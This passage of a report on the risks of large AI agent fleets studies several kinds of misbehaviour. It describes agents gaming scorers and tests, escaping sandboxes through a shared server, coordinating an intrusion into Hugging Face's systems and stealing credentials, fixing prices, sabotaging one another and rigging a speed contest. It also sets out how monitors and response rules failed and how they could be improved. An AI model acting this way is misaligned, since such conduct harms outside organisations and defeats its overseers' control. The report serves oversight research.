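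- On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

The researchers had not predicted any of this cheating. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

To find out which successes were real, the researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on the chatbot data and tried them on mathematics and programming. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The top-scoring method worked on both new datasets, while the other worked on mathematics and failed on programming. The researchers also took a method that had originally scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point,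 too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly, so this is weak evidence that the method was a false success. Still, a developer who had relied on the original score would have expected a much larger improvement.

The data used to test a method has to be different enough from the data used to develop it. On mathematics and programming, some of the agents' methods exploited patterns in the training data. These methods also did well on separate test questions, including ones meant to be unlike the training data, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

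### What a computer can check

Supporters of large fleets can reply that cheating is much harder when a computer checks the whole result. In Lean, for example, an agent can't get credit for a persuasive but wrong argument. The failure with DeepMind's agents was in the software around Lean, which didn't make sure they were proving the problem as set, and not in Lean's logic. A developer can greatly reduce this risk by keeping the original statement out of the agents' reach and comparing it with what they proved. Other tasks can't be checked as completely.

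| Task | What a computer can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Every step of the proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Factoring a large number | The whole answer, by multiplying the factors | Nothing about the answer |
| Speeding up a program | Its speed, and its output on chosen inputs | Wrong output on other inputs |
| Finding a security flaw | Whether an attack works on a clean copy of the software | Whether the flaw matters in normal use |
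| Improving a training method | Its score on new data | Tricks that also work on the new data |
| Writing a report or designing a game | Format, and whether the game runs | Whether anyone should believe the report or would enjoy the game |

Even a complete check shows only that the answer is right, not how the agent got it. A developer who just needs the factors of a number can use them wherever they came from, but if she is testing whether the model can factor large numbers, factors that the agent found online are no evidence that it can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for solutions to a capability test, and those solutions could have been correct.

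When no complete check exists, the developer can give her winners a test that the agents have never seen. Suppose 90% of honest winners and 5% of cheats pass it. Of her 10 honest winners and 100 cheats, nine honest winners and five cheats would remain, raising the honest share from 9% to 64%. A second test, just as good and independent of the first, would raise it to about 97%. But if the surviving cheats exploit a pattern that both tests share, the second test will remove almost none of them.

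Fresh tests are practical because only the winning runs need them. An expert who spends half an hour on each run would need 5,000 hours to check all 10,000, but only 55 hours to check the 110 winners. The developer has to keep the results from the agents, because agents that can submit to the fresh test repeatedly, as Anthropic's agents could with their scorer, can learn to exploit it too.

This remedy is less useful in training, where every attempt needs a score and an expert can't examine millions of them. OpenAI plans to add reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour and to set thresholds for stepping in when it appears during training. A developer can also have an expert examine a random sample of the winning runs. If the expert finds no cheats in a sample of 60, the developer can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that cheats make up no more than about 5% of all the winners,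 provided the expert would recognise a cheat.

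## Whether risk grows faster than the number of agents

The share of cheats among the winning runs does not depend on the size of the fleet, and neither does the share of runs that harm outsiders, if the runs are independent. If one run in 10,000 does serious harm, a fleet of 20,000 causes two serious harms on average and has an 86% chance of causing at least one.

Doubling the fleet from 20,000 runs to 40,000 doubles the average number of harms from two to four, so risk grows in proportion to the number of runs. The chance of at least one harm rises only from 86% to 98%, because it can't pass 100%. Two developers who launch 10,000 runs each put outsiders at the same total risk as one developer who launches 20,000, so a ban on very large fleets wouldn't reduce the risk if developers split them up. There is reason to worry about large fleets in particular only if runs affect one another or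 fail for the same reason.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, which affects the risk of harm as well as the chance of success. Suppose the 20,000 runs form 200 groups of 100, and the runs in each group either all do harm or all behave well. If each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the expected number of harmful runs is still two. But the chance of any harm drops from 86% to 2%, and when harm occurs, it comes from 100 runs at once.

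When agents make the same mistakes, harmful incidents become rarer but larger, and this alone doesn't raise the average harm. Whether that is worse depends on how well the affected people and systems can cope. A website moderator can delete two stray posts in a minute but can't keep up with thousands, and a server that easily handles one agent sending requests too quickly may fail when every agent does so.

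Anthropic produced the second problem in one of its August 2026 experiments. It asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. This might have worked for any one agent if the others had not done the same. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

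Agents showed similar habits in other experiments. In a writing workshop, several gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated game where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

Agents do not always correct a shared mistake by talking to each other. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These results probably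 overstate the problem in the outside world, where agents are more varied, but they are relevant to a developer running many copies of its own agent on similar tasks.

### When one discovery reaches every run

A shared channel can increase the average harm as well as concentrate it. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, and that one in ten of the other runs will use any way out that somebody posts. If *N* is the number of runs, *q* the chance that a run finds a way out and *s* the share that copies it, then roughly:

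expected harmful runs = *Nq* + *sN*(1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The first term counts the discoverers and the second counts the copiers, who need at least one discoverer.

| Runs | Chance that at least one finds a way out | Expected harmful runs if isolated | Expected harmful runs with a shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 633 |
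| 20,000 | 86% | 2 | 1,731 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10,010 |

Going from 100 runs to 1,000 multiplies the number of harmful runs by nearly 90, because a larger fleet has both more agents that might find a way out and more that might copy it. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by only 16. Once at least one agent is almost certain to find a way out, a second discovery adds little, and the number of harmful runs again grows roughly in proportion to the fleet, but by then about one run in ten does harm instead of one in 10,000.

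The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower. It was far higher in Vaid's programming experiments, where the agents could hardly miss the shared record. Agents in separate sandboxes may never find an unintended channel.

The management scholar Tom Davenport argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that the potential for mischief seems to rise with the number of agents and that large swarms should be outlawed. The table partly supports him, but only for agents that can share what they find. In the isolated column, the risk per run is the same for a fleet of 20,000 as for a fleet of 100. A limit on numbers would therefore restrict many harmless searches for proofs, while a developer with a few hundred agents and a carelessly configured shared server could still cause trouble.

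### Before July: notes on a shared server

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of separate runs combining in this way. It began with a message left on a server at OpenAI two months earlier.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on May 8 had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get out of its sandbox through a server that supplied software packages to many sandboxes. It failed, but left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent that also lacked a file it needed reasoned that agents elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the same server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information they had exchanged.

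In late June, agents taking a security test gained administrator control of the server, and on July 4 their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI replaced the server on July 6, which erased the messages agents had left one another. It approved new tests the next day, and by the evening of July 8 agents were leaving messages again.

OpenAI thinks training made this more likely. It trains its models to share work with helper agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents that lacked the tool during training improvised a channel, and the training reinforced the habit. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage in July was partly trained while the earlier messages were on the server, so deleting them could not remove anything it had already learned.

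### From one request for help to 700 attackers

The July test was ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, report that the test's creators think that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all got software from the same server.

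Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce a passing answer for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. Their discussion made this shared mistake worse, since agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers.

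The work became more organised when one agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had first asked for help and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents hoped to learn more about the scorer from data held by Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found and shared working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet.

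Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved in the effort against Hugging Face before another agent confirmed the discovery, and more than 90% were involved afterwards. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. In all, about 700 agents took part in the effort.

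At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something external ended the runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI had missed earlier alarms and didn't connect the break-in to its own tests until July 20.

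### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The agents collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging service. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached the product.

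The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They stored stolen material in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name. They also took over someone's application on the cloud service Modal, but did not harm Modal's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. In an earlier espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, AI carried out most of the operations under human direction.

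The damage is not proportional to the number of attackers. Many of the 700 agents repeated steps that others had already taken, and a second copy of a stolen password adds little harm. In the table above, the number of harmful runs grows faster than the fleet, but the harm may grow more slowly when every run attacks the same victim. However, the agents' discoveries outlasted the runs that made them. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control.

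### OpenAI's reading: a rare combination

OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal.

OpenAI's own figures support the first part well. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

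The full chain of events leading to Hugging Face may have been rare, but several of its parts were common in OpenAI's training and testing. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with others. Agents had used the package server to exchange messages in May, June and July, and other agents were filling the German wiki during the same months. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had identified six further incidents by September.

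OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that a model's instructions and software matter as much as its training. If the chance that a run finds a way out falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the chance that at least one of 20,000 runs does so falls from 86% to 2%.

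With a million runs, though, that chance is back to 63%. The result is also little evidence that the next test of this kind will be safe, because developers deliberately remove product safeguards from such tests.

### METR and Redwood's reading: more than any agent could do alone

Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, put more weight on what the agents did together. They list several achievements that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have managed, even if it ran for a very long time.

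In the clearest example, which involves the scorer, an agent could not learn what happened after it submitted its work because its run had ended. With a message board, it could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, sometimes under pressure. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but eventually decided to "honor" a promise to the group. A lone agent could not have done this even with more time, because it would have had no other agents to leave the results to.

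Sharing can also help an attack succeed by combining rare discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three independent discoveries and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. A single run has a one in a billion chance of making all three, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 isolated runs does so is about one in a million. If the 1,000 runs share their discoveries, there is a 63% chance that at least one run makes any given discovery, and a 25% chance that the group makes all three. With 100 sharing runs, the chance of making all three is about 0.09%, so a fleet ten times as large is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed.

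The Hugging Face break-in may not have needed this much cooperation. The achievements that Wijk and colleagues list concern the scorer, the agents' own records and shared tools, not the break-in. One agent found the login details and also made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face's servers. A single persistent agent might have made some of the same progress, though hundreds of agents could try many more routes before the company responded.

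Wijk and colleagues add that the agents never reached their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer, and that coordination may sometimes have distracted them. Some agents ignored others' requests to wait or interfered with their work. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and worry that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training. They also did not repeat the test with fewer runs, so it is unknown whether 2,000 agents would have produced a tenth of the trouble or almost none.

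### Newport's reading: separate loops on shared servers

Newport objects to how people described these events, such as the phrase "secret AI civilizations" used on a podcast. He wants to explain how ordinary programs could produce the same result.

Newport first described the agents as a small number of loops that each launched helpers, as everyday coding tools do. On September 1, after reading the METR report more closely, he corrected this to say that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate loops on the same servers, presumably to save time. He added that the agents' communication might have been somewhat predictable, since the model was reportedly tuned to cooperate. He also warned against treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of their motives, because models sometimes invent plausible reasons and may borrow them from science fiction.

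His account explains how the channel arose without anyone planning it. He also holds the developer responsible, since the developer chose the servers, the tools and the amount of supervision. OpenAI's and METR's findings are consistent with much of his account, since both organizations traced the messages to a server that all the runs could use.

Newport has more trouble explaining how effective the agents were. He compares a long loop to a game of telephone that ends in a garbled version of the original goal. The agents left their assigned task, but their actions followed a fairly consistent plan for getting a passing score. They divided up the work, tested one another's results and changed course when an experiment failed. A reader who replied to Newport pointed out that the agents' false belief about the scorer explains much of what they did. Attributing beliefs to an agent can help predict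 its behavior, whether or not anything in the program resembles a human mind.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, compares the agents to tribes rather than swarms. This comparison fits their loyalty to "peers" better than Newport's loops do. But a model trained on human writing and rewarded for cooperating might well produce such language, so the comparison doesn't explain where the loyalty came from.

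### Whether the message board changed the agents

The calculation for a shared channel assumes that a message can turn a harmless run into a harmful one. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the message board may instead have attracted agents that were already misbehaving, because an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was looking for a way to cheat. In that case, the board gave those agents better ways to cheat but led few others to start cheating.

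Selection of this kind probably explains why most of the fleet never joined. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 runs, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. But selection can't explain the jump from 20% to over 90% on July 11, since many of those agents had been on the board for hours before they joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they joined mainly because the attack looked useful. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scorer, 25 as having an assignment from another agent and 21 as mentioning helping others. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail. Agents sometimes also used other agents' behaviour as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside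 its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

Messages on shared channels occasionally spread restraint instead. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the restraint was very limited. Both agents were on a board devoted largely to cheating, and no agent there tried to alert a human.

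The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks developers underestimate the danger of many agents going wrong together. A bad idea could spread from agent to agent, or all the agents could encounter the same misleading feature in a website or a company's code. Blocking messages between agents would not help in the second case. The foundation also suggests that groups of agents will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members, because agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others. It concedes that the evidence from July is mixed, because the agents stayed focused on passing a test.

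### Agents that fix prices

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In another of its August experiments, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In theory, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched the public price listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. Either way, buyers would lose out, even though each agent was only doing its job.

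This makes shared channels harder to define, because anything that agents can both change and observe may serve as one. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough, and that safety will depend on the world agents share. The price experiment supports them, since testing a single seller could not have revealed the collusion. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) likewise considers a single model the wrong unit to study once agents from different owners bargain with one another. He asks whom people can turn to when many agents cause a harm that none of them caused alone.

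The experiment provides less evidence about how the number of agents affects risk. Human cartels usually become harder to maintain as more sellers join, because each has a reason to undercut the rest. Identical agents may have less trouble, since they tend to choose the same strategy, but Anthropic gives no comparison between groups of three and groups of eight.

### Agents that sabotage one another

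Agents with incompatible instructions can do damage without colluding. Anthropic set three copies of a model to work on the same program for four hours and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

The researchers set up an ordinary mix-up in instructions between agents sharing a computer. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as someone else's.

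How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first won by force and later undid what it had done. Most fights between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. In the better cases, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. More capable agents did not reliably avoid fighting, because they could also lock out their rivals faster.

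Agents could abandon their instructions even when they reached a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest over whose version of the program ran fastest. The agent using Rust, a language known for speed, considered how to propose measurements that looked neutral but would favour its version. It won, and the others gave up the tasks their users had set.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents form three pairs, while 20,000 form about 200 million. In practice, only pairs that use the same files, accounts or markets can interfere with each other, and a developer can separate most of those pairs.

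Anthropic varied the size of the group when it asked teams of agents to build a fantasy game. As teams grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared project fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Sonnet 5's agents shared more code but still completed most of their changes. The failed changes wasted work but didn't harm outsiders. Still, the results show that a problem that grows with team size in one model can largely disappear in the next.

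## Whether oversight can keep up with thousands of runs

Even a well-behaved model will occasionally go wrong across 20,000 runs, and the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and stops it. A person can follow one agent closely but can't read everything that 20,000 agents do, so programs have to do most of the monitoring, and people see only what those programs flag.

### What a monitor can watch

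A monitor can check each action an agent takes, such as a command or a web request, along with the reasoning the model writes beforehand, known as its chain of thought. Checking actions one at a time works well when an agent plainly sets out to delete somebody's files, but many harmful plans consist of steps that look ordinary. One agent leaving a file on a shared server is not alarming. If hundreds of agents do the same, the developer has a problem that checking each action separately would miss.

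To catch this, a monitor has to look at the whole fleet. In July 2026, counting files might have been enough. Wijk and colleagues report that the part of OpenAI's package server that agents used as their main message board held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 1.2 million of these belonged to messages. The investigators estimate from a first inspection that under 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. An engineer who knew the server's normal use could probably have seen that something was wrong without understanding the messages.

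A monitor can also watch the traffic leaving the environment, which doesn't require it to interpret an agent's intentions. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its own incident this way. The method is less useful for agents allowed to use the internet, because they produce a lot of legitimate traffic. It may also send an alert only once the data is already leaving.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

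A monitor that checks an action before the agent carries it out can prevent the harm altogether. But every check makes the agent wait, and every false alarm stops legitimate work. The monitor also has to assess the action without access to what the agent does next.

A review after a run ends can cover the whole run, compare it with other runs and has no fixed time limit. But the agent may already have sent an email or copied data by then, in which case the review can only limit further harm.

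A developer can combine the two by blocking only actions that are hard to undo and reviewing the rest afterwards. Suppose each run takes 500 actions and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If it checks every action, 39% of harmless runs will set off at least one false alarm. If she ended each of those runs, she would lose about 7,900 of her 20,000 runs to false alarms. If only five actions in each run affect anything outside the sandbox, and she ends runs only for alarms on those five, she loses about 100.

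### Ten thousand false alarms

Reviewing everything else is still a lot of work. The 20,000 runs take 10 million actions. Suppose that 20 are harmful and the monitor catches 18. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also produces about 10,000 false alarms, which take 833 hours to review at five minutes each. Fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. If the fleet finishes in 12 hours, the developer needs about 70 people reviewing alarms the whole time to keep up.

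| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hours to review them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 833 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8 | 15% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | under 1 | 64% |

The table assumes the monitor catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions at every rate. In practice, making a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually causes it to miss more harmful actions.

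She could instead have a slower, more careful AI model check the alarms before people do. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, her staff have about 116 alarms to read, of which about 16 are real. One person can read them all in about ten hours. As with a second test for cheats, this works only if the two models make different mistakes.

She may not need to review every alarm, either. In 100 hours, her staff can examine 1,200 of the original alarms, chosen at random. On average they will find only two of the 18 real ones, but they have a 90% chance of finding at least one. That could be enough for her to stop the fleet and investigate, but it would do little to prevent the other harmful actions if they happened before anyone looked.

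### The alarms of summer 2026

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the company knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
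| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package server | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It shut the agents out and disclosed the break-in on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of OpenAI's internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
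| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored | It told Hugging Face and went public the next day |

The failure on June 27 was that the responders let the run continue after they had traced the activity to a particular security test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. Their decision is easier to understand because the test asked agents to attack software, so the responders partly expected to see signs of an attack. A monitor for security tests has to distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on anything else.

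In late May, too, someone had seen the problem, but the information did not reach the right people. On July 5 OpenAI acted within a day but concentrated on the security flaws. The leaders handling the response did not realize that agents in separate runs had been working together, so they approved new tests without addressing that risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the company should have responded sooner to some early signals.

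From July 8 to July 19, OpenAI failed to detect what its agents were doing. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A better monitor would have helped most during these 11 days, and less in May and June, when people already had the evidence.

Nobody can say whether stopping the June run would have prevented the break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July and had to rebuild the message board. But a longer investigation in June might have persuaded OpenAI to separate its runs properly before it launched the next fleet.

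Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner, shutting the agents out about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI model that sorts security signals and identified the related ones. Hugging Face also had an easier job in one respect, because nobody is supposed to attack a company's working servers. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

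The July 19 alert shows how much agents can do while people investigate. In the hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the company's machines.

### OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards

OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they did not run on the July tests. The tests also lacked auto-review, a safeguard in OpenAI's coding product. When an agent requests an action that needs extra permission, a second model examines the request and either blocks it or asks the user.

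OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of the break-in. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Both claims are plausible because the attack took so many steps. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each harmful action and an agent takes ten of them, the monitor has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, provided its errors are independent. If the agent does its damage in a single action, the chance of catching it is 50%.

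However, OpenAI says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its review better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so their results are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar problem. It gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have had to sort through. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the claims rest on the company's own experiments.

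An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the June 27 alert did not stop the run. Auto-review would need changes too, because a fleet of 20,000 agents has no user at the keyboard to answer questions.

### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm and thirty to decide

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement applies whenever they use tools. The company is also adding monitors for its networks, accounts and machines, and building software that can stop every run of a particular test or model at once.

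OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Pausing by default puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It would probably have changed the outcome in June, because the responders had no reason to think the alert was false.

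If each step takes the full half hour, the agents have an hour before anyone pauses them. On July 11, they posted working Hugging Face passwords to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, so a one-hour response would have been too slow to prevent that. But they did not run their own commands on those servers until more than 11 hours after the first extraction, so pausing them within an hour would have prevented most of the damage.

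The new rule will also be hard to follow if false alarms are common. Suppose one in 100 of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example seems serious enough to page someone. At 30 minutes each, those 100 alarms would take staff 50 hours to resolve, and each could halt legitimate research. After so many false alarms, staff may also check new ones less carefully.

### Using AI to read the records

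People cannot read all the records of a large fleet without help. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript were two million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators used AI agents for most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. An equally thorough review of 20,000 runs would cost about $6 million, although most runs are shorter and a routine check could be much simpler.

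Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse its attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would normally take days. The commercial models it first tried refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar refusals until OpenAI gave them access without the filters.

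The AI readers made mistakes that a careful person probably would have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent proposing a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check in detail.

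An AI reader might also deliberately hide something. The readers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and other agents using that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their readers lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Using a different model as the reader would reduce this risk, though even models from different companies can share weaknesses.

A developer can measure a monitor's reliability by giving it records whose contents she already knows. If it catches 90 of 100 planted problems, she can reasonably estimate how often it will catch problems of the same kind. OpenAI plans to test its controls regularly in a similar way. Because nobody can plant every kind of misconduct, people should still read at least a sample of the records.

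### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An AI company that monitors its own agents also decides what the public hears about them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports. However, Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according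 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had left evidence out, but readers have to trust its judgement about what the missing evidence contains.

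OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and cheating. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will also study whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning, which bears directly on OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

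OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge, but considers the four organisations good choices and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

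Evaluators traditionally test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the argument is sound. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a test before release would not have included it.

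The July investigation shows how much an outside review depends on the terms of access. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided nearly 1,200 from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators say the extra visits and data substantially deepened their understanding, and they revised much of their report. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

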